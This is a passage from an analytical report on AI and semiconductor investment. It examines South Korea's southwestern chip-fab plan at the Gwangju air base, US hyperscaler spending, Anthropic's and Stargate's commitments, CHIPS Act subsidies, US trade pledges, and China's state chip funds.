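The tax credit could therefore be the state's largest contribution, at more than five times the 2027 allocation for all three projects, though its cost would be spread over many years.

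A change in competition law could also help SK Hynix raise money. The company is two levels below SK Group's holding company, and the law requires a firm in that position to own 100% of any subsidiary. It therefore can't set up a company with outside investors to build a fab and lease it to SK Hynix. In December 2025 the government proposed lowering the requirement to 50% for advanced industries. SK Hynix hardly needs outside investors now, but it might in a downturn.

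Public money also depends on the memory boom. The budget proposal forecast 162.3 trillion won of additional tax revenue in 2027, and the chip industry's profits are a major reason. Korea Pro warned that the windfall could disappear starting in 2029, when the first southwestern fab should be nearing completion. If memory prices fell, both the companies and the government would have less to spend.

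### The Gwangju air base

On 6 July, a week after the announcement, the government chose the Gwangju air base as the site for the southwestern fabs. Lim (2026), in *호남 반도체 클러스터, 광주 군 공항 부지에 조성키로*, reported that the chipmakers had called it the most suitable location in the region. The site has about 8.3 square kilometres of already level land, but the air force still uses the base, and civilian airlines share the runway.

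The official timetable looks like this:

| Step | Target |
|---|---|
| Civilian flights can move to Muan airport, once a rail extension opens | December 2027 |
| Power and water supply ready | 2028 |
| Air force units move temporarily to other bases | Mid-2028 |
| First stage of fab construction complete | 2029 |
| First memory production | June 2030 |
| New air base at Muan complete | End of 2032 |

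The dates come mainly from Kwon's *삼성·SK 호남 반도체…광주 군공항 '이전비용·한미협의·작전공백' 변수* (2026), Jang's *광주 군공항 이전·반도체 산단 병행 추진…2029년 팹 1차 완공* (2026) and Nam's *Tight timeline puts southwestern chip cluster plan at risk* (2026). The new base would open two and a half years after the fabs start production, so the government plans to move Gwangju's units to the bases at Yecheon, Seosan and Chungju in the meantime. Construction would begin on the ammunition depot's land, which the government expects to free up first.

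**The vote in Muan.** Muan, a rural county west of Gwangju, has to agree to host the new base. Local opposition had already delayed the move for more than a decade. The county set three conditions: moving Gwangju's civilian airport to Muan first, 1 trillion won of financial support, and a national industrial complex (Han, 2026, *민형배 시장-김산 무안군수, '서남권 반도체 클러스터' 조성 적극 협력*).

Muan promised full cooperation after the June announcement, but the agreement was shaky. On 4 August President Lee publicly scolded the county for attaching conditions to a national project, as Moon (2026) reported in *3대 메가 '속도전' 나선 李…10일 2차 민관합동 점검회의*. Four days later the county governor met the mayor of Gwangju and again promised to cooperate.

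By the end of August, Muan's Mangun township was the candidate site. Seoul Shinmun's *후보지 선정된 '광주 군공항 이전' 사업…'주민투표'만 남았다* (2026) listed the remaining steps: settling the support plan, holding a local vote in about October, submitting the county's application and obtaining the defence ministry's final decision. In September, a Muan citizens' group demanded written promises before any vote, as Seo reported in *무안 시민단체 "주민투표 전에 지원방안 명문화" 촉구* (2026). On 26 October, officials were still working through the county's requests, according to Han's *전남광주통합특별시, '군공항 이전·무안 발전' 지원 총력* (2026).

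People in neighbouring Sinan county object too. About 500 of them planned to rally on 27 October because, they said, officials had not shared noise studies with them, as Kim Sun-deok (2026) reported in *'광주 군공항 후보지 인접' 신안군 주민들, 27일 총궐기*.

With the temporary move, a delay in Muan wouldn't automatically delay the fabs. But if the county voted no, the units would leave Gwangju without a permanent base to go to, and the air force and the United States would have more reason to object.

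**American consent.** Gwangju is one of five Korean bases where US aircraft can deploy quickly in a crisis. Seoul has to agree on the move with Washington and follow the procedure for returning land that US forces have the right to use. This land covers about 1.7 square kilometres, equal to about a fifth of the planned chip site. In July the US Seventh Air Force said it had "important military interests" at Gwangju (Anna Park, 2026, *Gwangju Airport semiconductor hub plan risks new Korea-US friction*). The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said in October that he knew of no major problem in the talks. But some Korean defence analysts worry that spreading aircraft and equipment over three bases would reduce military capability, particularly if the move is rushed.

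**Soil.** The government has to check land returned by the United States for contamination and clean it. Yoon Young-dae, an adviser to the city of Daegu on moving military sites, said that clean-up at former US bases in Uijeongbu and Dongducheon took at least four to five years. If clean-up at Gwangju took as long and began in mid-2028, that land would be ready in mid-2032 at the earliest, two years after the production target. Only part of the base is in American use, so the first fab could perhaps go elsewhere on the site, but the rest of the airfield and the ammunition depot may be contaminated too.

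The four fabs would need 6.3 GW of electricity. *Reliance on nuclear power clouds southwestern chip cluster plan* (Nam, 2026) cites a climate ministry estimate that the region has 3 to 5 GW of spare generating capacity. That leaves a gap of 1.3 to 3.3 GW, or up to about the output of two large nuclear reactors. The government is considering four new reactors, two at the region's Hanbit plant and two in the southeast. A reactor normally takes about 15 years to build. The climate minister thinks seven years is possible on a suitable site, which would still mean finishing in 2033.

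The first fabs may not have to wait for them. If all four use the same amount of power, each needs about 1.6 GW, so one fab for each company would need 3.2 GW in total. That is close to the bottom of the ministry's range for spare capacity, so the shortage would mainly affect the third and fourth fabs. The ministry's estimate may be optimistic, though, if much of that capacity is solar, because fabs run day and night. Hanbit's pools for spent fuel are also running out of space. They were more than 85% full in March and will fill up by 2030 at the current rate.

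The government has a reasonable reply to some of this. Kim Woo-chang, the presidential secretary for AI policy, pointed out that the southwest can add more renewable power and that the national grid can bring in electricity from elsewhere (The Korea Times, *Presidential official refutes electricity supply concerns over Honam chip cluster plan*, 2026). But bringing it in may require new power lines, which have met fierce local opposition. Protests against a line through Miryang, in the southeast, lasted for years.

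The climate ministry promised the site 650,000 tonnes of water a day, Lee Han-eol (2026) reported in *기후장관 "서남권 반도체 공장에 전력 6.3GW·용수 65만톤 적기 공급"*. Part of this would come from raising Dongbok Dam, which the city of Gwangju owns. The government is considering taking over the dam to speed up the work. A higher dam stores more water only if enough rain falls, and in the drought of early 2023 the reservoir dropped to about a fifth of its capacity.

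**Workers.** Experienced chip engineers mostly live near Seoul, and the chipmakers at first preferred to expand at Yongin partly because moving staff there would be easier. The government plans to cut income tax for people who work in the new special zones. Ministers disagree about whether to exempt these zones from the 52-hour limit on the working week. The industry minister favours more flexible hours, but the labour minister is sceptical because the chipmakers have been earning enormous profits under the present limit.

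### How long Yongin took

The deputy industry minister, Moon Shin-hak, said in July that securing land for the national chip complex at Yongin had taken seven to nine years. He wanted to prepare the southwestern site in two or three.

The published dates for Yongin are somewhat better than that. The government chose the site for Samsung's complex in March 2023 and approved the plan less than two years later. Site work was due to begin in October 2026, and Samsung should be able to start building its first fab by 2028 (Ko, 2026, *Yongin national chip cluster construction begins this month amid compensation, fast-track risks*). That is about five years after the government chose the site. Moon may have been thinking of SK Hynix's separate site at Yongin, which dates from 2019, or of how long such projects normally take.

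Even at the faster pace, construction at Gwangju would start only in mid-2031, a year after the government wants the first chips. Gwangju has one advantage over Yongin, which is that the defence ministry owns the base, whereas more than half of the landowners at Yongin have rejected the compensation on offer. The government also says it has learned to approve such projects faster. But at Gwangju it also has to move the air force and consult a foreign military, which it didn't have to do at Yongin.

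Production by June 2030 is still possible if the depot land is clean, the Americans agree quickly and the companies build on part of the site while the air force leaves the rest. A delay in any of these would probably mean missing that date. A small first production line in 2031 or 2032 seems more likely, with most of the 800 trillion won coming later.

### What happened to the plans of 2021 and 2023

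Earlier Korean governments also announced very large chip plans. In May 2021, President Moon Jae-in's government presented a strategy under which companies would invest 510 trillion won by 2030. The strategy aimed to make the country strong in logic chips as well as memory.

The investment in memory has paid off, but the push into logic has not. Memory brought in 140.7 trillion of the 147.1 trillion won in revenue that Samsung's chip division earned in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung doesn't publish separate profits for its foundry and chip-design businesses, and Korean brokers think both are still losing money. In a sign of improvement, Samsung expects to win more than twice as many orders for its most advanced foundry process this year as last.

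The main project of the 2023 plan was Samsung's complex at Yongin, for which the company pledged 300 trillion won over 20 years. The government of the time presented it as a centre for logic chips, but it will now make memory chips as well. The project has continued after a change of president, though site work was only beginning more than three years after the announcement.

SK Hynix's project at Yongin has changed even more. The company estimated its cost at about 120 trillion won in 2019. The figure is now 600 trillion, and fabs are already under construction. These are only three cases, but they suggest that Korean chip companies are more likely to change their plans than to abandon them, often building later than promised and choosing whatever is most profitable by then.

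### Why the southwest?

The opposition People Power Party argues that the government chose the southwest, President Lee's political base, to reward its voters. At a parliamentary audit on 6 October, the opposition lawmaker Cho Ji-yeon said that the region would receive 1.5 trillion of about 3.05 trillion won in the megaproject budget, while no other region she listed would get even 1% (Park Ji-eun, 2026, *김정관 "호남 반도체, 인프라 안되면 기업 투자 안 해도 돼"*). Her total is much smaller than the 21.3 trillion won in the budget proposal, so it must cover less of the spending.

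Accounts also differ on who first suggested the southwest. Cho said the industry ministry claimed the companies had proposed it, but that the companies told her they had never proposed a particular region. Kim, the industry minister, said his ministry had given both companies material on possible sites, probably in the first quarter, and that each had chosen the air base without knowing the other's choice.

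A remark from a lawmaker in the president's own party gives the opposition some support. In July, Park Sun-won told party members in Gwangju that Lee had long been thinking about how to repay the region, according to Han (2026), in *박선원 "광주 군 공항 이전, 호남 반도체 클러스터 첫 관문"*. Park said Lee had first considered data centres but decided they would create too few jobs. Park was running for a party post and had good reason to please his audience, so this is weak evidence of how Lee decided.

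The government replies that the area around Seoul has run out of room for more fabs. Kim told the audit that once all the Yongin fabs are complete, finding water for more near the capital will be practically impossible. Kim Woo-chang made a similar argument about electricity, saying the country had to build near its power stations.

This is a good argument for building outside the capital region, but a weaker one for choosing Gwangju, because the southeast and the east coast also have large power stations. It also doesn't explain the 2030 deadline, which falls at the end of Lee's single term. Kim argues that South Korea must move quickly and use the present boom to stay ahead of China, or risk repeating what happened in display screens, where Chinese firms overtook Korean ones. Both sides are probably partly right. South Korea needs another large chip site, but politics seems to have influenced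 its location and deadline.

The opposition also objects to how the government is spending public money. About 6 trillion won of work for the southwestern site has skipped the feasibility study that large public projects normally require. Kim could not recall another project of that size with such an exemption. Opposition lawmaker Kim Do-eup complained that the application had no cost breakdown and treated the air base's move as settled, although talks with the US military were continuing.

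### The position at the end of 2026

Construction has started on other parts of the plan. On 12 November Samsung broke ground on three projects in the central region, at a ceremony in Asan that President Lee attended. In the southwest, preparations were still under way in mid-November, and Ahn (2026), in *정부, 반도체 생태계 확장 사활…메가프로젝트 입지 논란은 여전*, called the air base the biggest uncertainty there. Ahn also reports that the president has been holding monthly meetings to resolve problems with land, power and water.

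The state is preparing to spend about 6 trillion won on a site in Gwangju, but Samsung and SK Hynix have not committed to using it. When an opposition lawmaker asked at the October audit whether the companies could stay away if they judged the infrastructure inadequate, the industry minister said yes.

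## The United States: private data-centre spending, chip subsidies and trade deals

The United States has no single plan like South Korea's, and its money comes from three sources. Technology companies build data centres with their own and borrowed money, the federal government subsidises chip factories, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have promised investment in return for lower tariffs. Data-centre spending is by far the largest. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta expect combined capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would spend $880 billion, the size of South Korea's plan, in a little over fourteen months.

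### What the hyperscalers spend

The table uses the companies' third-quarter reports, which Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, brought together.

| Company | Spent, July to September 2026 | Company's forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
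| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135 billion to $145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720 billion to $740 billion |

By the end of September the four had spent more than $515 billion. To meet their forecasts, they need to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter, about as much as in the third. They have therefore already spent most of their 2026 total, whereas nearly all of the Korean total has only been announced.

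The total overstates American AI investment because all four companies also build abroad and some of the money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion, and much of the rest presumably went to warehouses and delivery. But the total also leaves out Oracle, specialised data-centre developers and AI companies that build their own data centres.

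Even near-term spending forecasts can be wrong. Microsoft expected to spend more than $50 billion in the quarter but fell about $5 billion short, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. The company's finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed the shortfall to other firms delivering capacity late, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. She also said that demand still exceeded supply.

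None of the four gives a precise figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Meta is still working on its budget and has given no range, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). The trillion-dollar totals in the press are therefore outsiders' forecasts:

- Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion between them.
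- Melissa Otto of S&P Global expects spending on technology infrastructure to reach $1.2 trillion, up from $790 billion in 2026 and $404 billion in 2025, as reported in Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.
- The market research firm TrendForce expects more than $1.5 trillion, up from $957 billion in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. This covers nine companies, four of them Chinese, so it is not a figure for the United States.

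Companies will have to repeat much of this spending. About 65% of Alphabet's third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to use for six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. Epoch AI similarly estimates that computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a data centre. A company that buys $100 billion of servers in 2026 will need to replace most of them by about 2032 to keep the same number running.

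### How they pay for it

Most of the hyperscalers can no longer pay for their data centres out of the cash their businesses produce, as they could until recently. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

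Amazon has the most negative free cash flow. Its total over twelve months fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion for the quarter, partly because of a European fine and a build-up of inventory. Meta's was minus $2.1 billion. Microsoft expects its free cash flow to stay positive through its 2027 financial year.

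Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan", and he is probably right, since these companies are among the most profitable in the world. But investors are getting nervous. After Alphabet reported its results, it lost about $500 billion in market value in one day, partly because of the spending and partly because its search business was growing more slowly.

A company whose free cash flow is negative can use its savings, sell shares or borrow, and the debt doesn't have to be in its own name. Meta is building data centres in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It has agreed to invest 20%, or $8.2 billion, and outside investors will supply the other $32.8 billion. Meta will rent the buildings, starting in 2028 at one site and 2029 at the other.

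Under terms that Meta announced in October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the joint company developing the Louisiana project, and Meta owns the rest. The company borrows to develop the site, and Meta's rent is meant to repay the lenders. Meta's first lease lasts only four years, with options to extend it. To reassure the lenders, Meta promised to make a payment if it leaves and the site is worth less than an agreed amount, so it still bears part of the risk that nobody else will want the building.

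A company's capital expenditure may not include spending of this kind. Fitzgerald was unsure whether Meta's would include even its own 20%. The $720 billion to $740 billion could therefore leave out a lot of construction that the four companies have prompted and will pay for later as rent.

Alphabet also had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, along with $152 billion in leases that had yet to begin and other obligations. The purchase commitments alone exceed South Korea's $880 billion plan. They cover several years of equipment, inventory and energy. Part of them will appear in future capital expenditure, so adding them to capital expenditure would count some spending twice.

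### Anthropic's $895 billion

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, disclosed $895.4 billion of future spending commitments in the prospectus for its stock market listing, about $15 billion more than the headline figure for South Korea's plan. Most of it is for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

The Korean figure consists mostly of intentions. Anthropic's consists of contracts, but they are not all equally firm. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives a breakdown:

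| Part of the total | Amount |
|---|---|
| Falls in the period through 2030 | about $447.5 billion |
| Falls later, nearly all of it between 2031 and 2045 | about $447.9 billion |
| Anthropic can cancel, or conditions must be met first (across both periods) | about $213.8 billion |

Anthropic's commitments come to about $682 billion without the contracts that it can cancel or that depend on conditions. The full total includes those contracts but leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that the company expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount. Including everything brings the commitments to nearly $1.1 trillion.

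Many of the contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning Anthropic must pay for a minimum amount of computing even if it doesn't use it. The minimums are $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic pays only as the capacity becomes available, so if Google finishes a data centre a year late, the payments for it should start late too.

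Anthropic signs such long contracts because computing capacity costs much more on short-term ones. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, and it blamed the loss mainly on capacity it had bought at short notice. Longer contracts lower the price but prevent the company from buying less if demand falls.

Many of Anthropic's customers can still reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had yet to earn. It has been offering discounts to business customers who sign for several years and guarantee a minimum payment.

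Anthropic can probably meet its payments for the next year. About $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September, roughly a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and it also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The later payments will be harder to meet. The $447.5 billion due through 2030 averages about $105 billion a year, so revenue would have to rise by more than half from its third-quarter rate just to equal these payments, before staff and other costs. That is quite possible, since revenue grew 47% in the third quarter alone, but it depends on the AI boom continuing.

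Anthropic's commitments also overlap with the hyperscalers' capital expenditure. Google, for example, can use Anthropic's payments to buy servers, so adding Anthropic's commitments to Google's spending would count some data centres twice.

Lenders finance construction against long contracts like these, which works well as long as the customer can pay. If an AI company failed, its cloud providers would lose the expected income but still owe their own lenders and suppliers. Google or Amazon could absorb such a large loss much more easily than a small developer with one tenant.

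### Stargate

Stargate is the closest the United States has come to an announcement like South Korea's. President Trump presented it at the White House on 21 January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle. Those three companies and MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology fund, were the original investors. The partners said they intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion "immediately". The federal government did not provide the $500 billion.

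The target was later stated as 10 GW, which works out to $50 billion per gigawatt. That is a little above the Korean plan's $43 billion, and high enough to suggest that the figure includes the computing hardware.

In September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five more sites, which they said brought planned capacity to nearly 7 GW and planned investment to more than $400 billion over three years. The project had found locations for most of its capacity within eight months, but it had built little of it, and only the first site, at Abilene in Texas, was partly running.

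Several companies share Stargate's financing. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe and its partners had raised $15 billion in debt and equity by May 2025. Oracle supplies the computing there and rents it to OpenAI. Under a wider agreement for up to 4.5 GW, OpenAI is to pay Oracle more than $300 billion over five years, and Oracle has borrowed heavily to expand its cloud business. Each site needs its own lenders because the $500 billion was never raised up front, and most of those lenders depend on OpenAI being able to pay its bills.

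This also makes it hard to add Stargate's total to anyone else's without double counting. The $300 billion is a cost to OpenAI and revenue to Oracle, and part of it pays for servers that Oracle includes in its own capital expenditure.

### Chip subsidies

The $52.7 billion CHIPS Act is much smaller than the four hyperscalers' spending. By April 2026, the Department of Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion for factories, about what those four companies spend in six days.

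The department pays out each award as the company reaches milestones, so the company normally has to pay its builders and suppliers first. This protects taxpayers if a project stops halfway, but the grant does little for a company that can't raise the money to begin.

The tax credit is probably worth more than the grants to most large chipmakers. A law of July 2025 raised it from 25% to 35% for equipment and buildings that enter service after 2025. A company that owes too little tax to use the credit can take it as cash, so it works much like a grant. If 80% of the cost of Samsung's $37 billion Texas project qualified at the higher rate, the credit would be worth about $10.4 billion, more than twice Samsung's award.

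The credit also has no fixed budget. Congress capped the factory grants at $39 billion, but the credit's cost rises with every fab companies build.

To qualify for the credit, a company must begin construction by the end of 2026, a deadline set by the CHIPS Act and left unchanged by the 2025 law. It can do so by starting significant physical work or by spending at least 5% of the project's cost. The company claims the credit when the fab opens, which can be years later, so most of the cost to the federal government will come after the deadline. The deadline gives chipmakers a strong reason to start work in 2026 on projects they might otherwise have begun later, so a burst of groundbreakings this year would be weak evidence of a lasting increase in investment.

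The credit could be worth far more than CHIPS awards to Micron, the only large American maker of memory chips. In June 2025 Micron announced a $200 billion plan, including $150 billion for manufacturing, with fabs in Idaho, New York and Virginia. Its CHIPS awards come to about $6.4 billion, or 3% of the plan. If three-quarters of the manufacturing money qualified for a 35% credit, Micron would receive about $39 billion, as much as the entire factory grant budget.

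That estimate is an upper limit. Micron plans to build in New York over about two decades and broke ground there only in January 2026. Later fabs will qualify only if the tax rules treat them as part of a project that has already begun. Like Samsung and SK Hynix, Micron can slow down if memory prices fall.

#### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the government agreed to buy just under 10% of Intel, the biggest American chipmaker that both designs and makes its own logic chips, paying $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. Intel was already due to receive all of this money, $5.7 billion of it in CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion from a program to make secure chips for the armed forces. The government had previously paid Intel another $2.2 billion in grants.

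The deal turned grants into an investment, which gave taxpayers a chance of profit. Intel's shares finished 2025 well above the price the government paid. This came at the expense of existing shareholders, who each now owned a smaller part of the company.

In return, Intel received the $5.7 billion sooner and no longer had to meet most of the project milestones attached to it, so the government gave up some of its power to insist on new factories. A grant with milestones pays only for factories that Intel builds, whereas shares can rise in value even if Intel cancels one. The new terms are probably better than the old ones at making money for taxpayers, but they may be worse at getting factories built.

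### Trade deals

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have pledged a combined $1.15 trillion of investment in the United States, not counting Taiwan's credit guarantees. The money covers energy, ships, minerals and medicines as well as chips and AI, so it is not an AI program. These are the terms that the governments signed in 2025 and January 2026:

| Partner | Pledge | How much is cash | Promise on US chip tariffs |
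|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $550 billion in equity, loans and guarantees | Japan's negotiator expected equity to be only 1% to 2% | Treatment no worse than other partners receive |
| South Korea | $350 billion | $200 billion, at up to $20 billion a year; $150 billion is for shipbuilding | Terms no worse than for a partner with at least as much chip trade |
| Taiwan | $250 billion of company investment, plus $250 billion of credit guarantees | Companies' own spending; the guarantees cost nothing unless borrowers default | Tariff-free quotas for companies that build US fabs |

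#### Japan

The Japanese agreement gives the United States most of the control. A committee chaired by the US commerce secretary recommends projects, and the president has until January 2029 to choose among them. After each choice, Japan has 45 business days to provide the money, mainly through its state-owned lender and export insurer. Japan may refuse, but the United States may then raise tariffs on Japanese goods.

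Japan and the United States share each project's cash equally until Japan has received an agreed amount, after which the United States takes 90%. The side that puts up the money would ordinarily expect to keep most of the profit.

If equity made up 2% of the $550 billion total, Japan would put about $11 billion into shares. The other $539 billion would be loans and guarantees, most of which Japan should get back if the projects succeed. A loan pays for construction, as a hyperscaler's cash spending does, but a guarantee may only help a company borrow money it could have borrowed anyway at a somewhat higher rate.

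In February 2026 the United States and Japan named the first three projects under Japan's pledge, worth about $36 billion, or 6.5% of the total. About $33 billion was for a 9.2 GW gas-fired power station in Ohio, and the rest was for an oil export terminal and a factory for industrial diamonds. The power station could supply several very large data centres, but none of the three projects was a chip fab. A second group, named in March, was also mainly for electricity. Japan has not necessarily paid for the named projects, because the lenders pay out as work proceeds.

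#### South Korea

South Korea negotiated a limit of $20 billion a year on its $200 billion cash commitment because its government feared that converting more won into dollars would weaken the currency. Paying the full amount would therefore take at least ten years, and South Korea can ask to delay payments if markets become unstable. Only this $200 billion could go to AI or chips, because the other $150 billion, which can include loans, guarantees and companies' own investment, is for ships.

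Korea's cash and profit terms otherwise resemble Japan's, with profits split equally until Korea recovers its money. Under the agreement, projects should also be commercially reasonable, which gives Seoul some grounds to object to a bad one.

The investment was slow to start. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to raise tariffs on Korean goods from 15% to 25% because South Korea's parliament had not passed the law needed to carry out the deal. Parliament passed it in March. The $20 billion is less than a quarter of the $88 billion a year that South Korea's domestic plan would average over a decade.

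#### Taiwan

Taiwan's $250 billion in investment depends mostly on what its companies choose to build, and American officials count some of TSMC's earlier Arizona pledge towards it. The other $250 billion is credit guarantees from the Taiwanese government to help smaller suppliers follow the large chipmakers to the United States. The two sums should not be added to get $500 billion, because the guaranteed loans can pay for investment already counted in the first.

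While a Taiwanese company is building a US fab, it can import chips equal to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the special chip tariffs. Once the fab is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times. A company building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month free of those tariffs during construction and 30,000 afterwards.

The value of tariff relief depends on how high the chip tariffs are. In August 2025 the president threatened a tariff of about 100%, but in January 2026 he imposed 25% on a narrow group of advanced chips, with an exemption for chips used in American data centres. If the tariffs stay that narrow, relief is worth little except as protection against wider tariffs that might follow.

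#### How binding the pledges are

The Japanese and Korean agreements are not legally binding, so this report classes most of the money as announced. The pressure to pay comes from tariffs, and it weakened in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the president's tariffs did not authorise them. The tariffs on cars and chips, the exports that the three partners worry about most, rest on another law and survived the ruling, so the partners still have a good reason to keep their promises. But later tariff changes could change what each country thinks its pledge is worth.

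### What the government wants, and what the economy gains

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes AI as a race that the United States must win. It calls for faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants. Washington mostly lets companies choose what to build, and the size of their spending suggests they need little financial encouragement to build data centres.

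Making chips in the United States is a harder goal, so the subsidies and trade deals concentrate on it more. When Congress passed the CHIPS Act, the country made almost none of the world's most advanced logic chips. American firms designed the leading AI processors, but TSMC made them in Taiwan, and most of the memory came from South Korea. Spending more on data centres increases this dependence, at least until new US fabs open.

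Imports also reduce what the boom adds to the American economy. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US output by about 0.3%. The four hyperscalers' capital expenditure for 2026 equals more than 2% of output. Imported equipment explains much of the gap, although the two percentages measure different things and some of the spending is abroad. A $3 million rack of servers from Taiwan adds $3 million to both investment and imports, so buying it adds nothing directly to American output.

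Furman put the effect at about 0.6% after including the extra spending by people who felt richer as share prices rose with the boom. That spending could reverse quickly if share prices fell. The larger economic case for the data centres is that AI will make workers more productive, but Furman called the evidence of that so far "debatable and not large".

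## China: state funds, planned computing capacity and self-sufficiency

China's planning agency expects 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. The four American hyperscalers plan to spend more than that in 2026 alone. But a lack of chips probably limits China more than a lack of money. US export controls keep it from buying the best AI processors and the machines needed to make them, so much of its public money goes towards building a domestic supply.

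### The Big Fund

The state's main tool for this is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which buys shares in chip companies. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The total is 687 billion yuan, or about $96 billion at the exchange rates of the time.

The third round has 19 shareholders. TechNode (2024) reported that the finance ministry holds 17.4% (60 billion yuan) and China Development Bank's investment arm holds 10.5% (36 billion yuan). The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that the six largest state-owned banks also disclosed contributions, which came to about 114 billion yuan, a third of the fund.

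The 344 billion yuan is registered capital, which the shareholders have committed to pay in, and most of it has not yet been spent. The banks said they expected to pay their shares within ten years. If all the shareholders paid evenly over that time, the fund would receive about 34 billion yuan (roughly $5 billion) a year, less than the $7.3 billion that SMIC, China's largest foundry, spent on buildings and equipment in 2024.

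The Big Fund's third round, at $47.5 billion, is somewhat larger than the $39 billion that the CHIPS Act provided for factories. The fund may get its money back by selling the shares it holds.

The fund makes many of its investments through smaller funds. One of these, the 71 billion yuan SDIC Jixin, bought 25% of Nantong Crystal, a company whose synthetic quartz goes into the patterned masks used in chipmaking, according to DQIndia's *China’s Big Fund Phase III invests in lithographic material related company*. Nantong Crystal issued new shares for the deal, so the money went to the company rather than to an earlier investor.

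Quartz is a typical investment for the Big Fund's third round. The first two rounds paid largely for fabs, but TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) describes a move towards advanced packaging, chipmaking equipment, materials and computing chips. The shift makes sense under export controls, because a new fab is of little use if its owner can't buy machines for it.

### Cities, insurers and the venture fund

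Cities and provinces run their own funds, and they often invest alongside private companies. In January 2026, Shanghai's three main industry funds chose 17 smaller funds to support: four for chips, six for AI and seven for biomedicine. Shanghai would put in 4.71 billion yuan ($677 million) of a combined 22.89 billion, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). Other investors would therefore supply nearly four yuan for each yuan from the city.

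A chip fund set up in June has mixed ownership. The memory-chip maker CXMT led it and holds 30% through an affiliate, a Shanghai city fund has 20%, and an Alibaba subsidiary has about 10%, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu*. The fund has 3.91 billion yuan ($577 million) for research that takes too long for ordinary venture investors.

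The government also wants insurers to invest more in chips, since they hold savings for decades. Li (2026) reported in *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy* that the state-owned insurer China Life would put up 4.999 billion yuan of a 5 billion yuan chip fund. If the fund loses money, the loss will fall on the insurer rather than on the government's budget.

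In March 2025 the government announced a much larger national venture fund, expected to raise $138 billion over 20 years from local governments and private firms, as Nover reported. That averages about $7 billion a year, and AI is only one of the fields the fund covers. The fund began operating in December 2025 with three regional funds of more than 50 billion yuan each. It is meant for young companies developing difficult technology, according to Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026).

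China's total state investment is hard to calculate because the funds invest in one another. If Shanghai puts 1 billion yuan into a 5 billion yuan fund, which then invests in a 20 billion yuan factory, adding the three figures gives 26 billion yuan for a factory that cost 20 billion.

### Tax relief and cheap power

Since 2020, China has let companies that make chips on 28-nanometre or more advanced processes pay no corporate income tax for ten years if their project is meant to operate for more than 15. The exemption doesn't help a company without profits, so the US tax credit, which companies can take in cash, is more useful to a new chipmaker.

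The state helps data centres mainly with location and power. Under "East Data, West Computing", a program that began in 2022, the government encourages companies in the crowded east to send computing work to western and inland provinces, where land and renewable electricity are cheaper. In June 2026, Chongqing's government adopted a plan to use power and data centres in Xinjiang, in the far west. It wants to have 100,000 petaflops of AI computing to share among users by 2027. By the usual measure, that roughly equals 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, a model from 2022.

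In 2025 some provinces, including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, offered to cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres using Chinese chips. Chinese AI chips generally use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, so the discount removes one reason to prefer Nvidia. The discount goes to data centres but indirectly subsidises Huawei and other Chinese chip designers.

### The $295 billion data-centre plan

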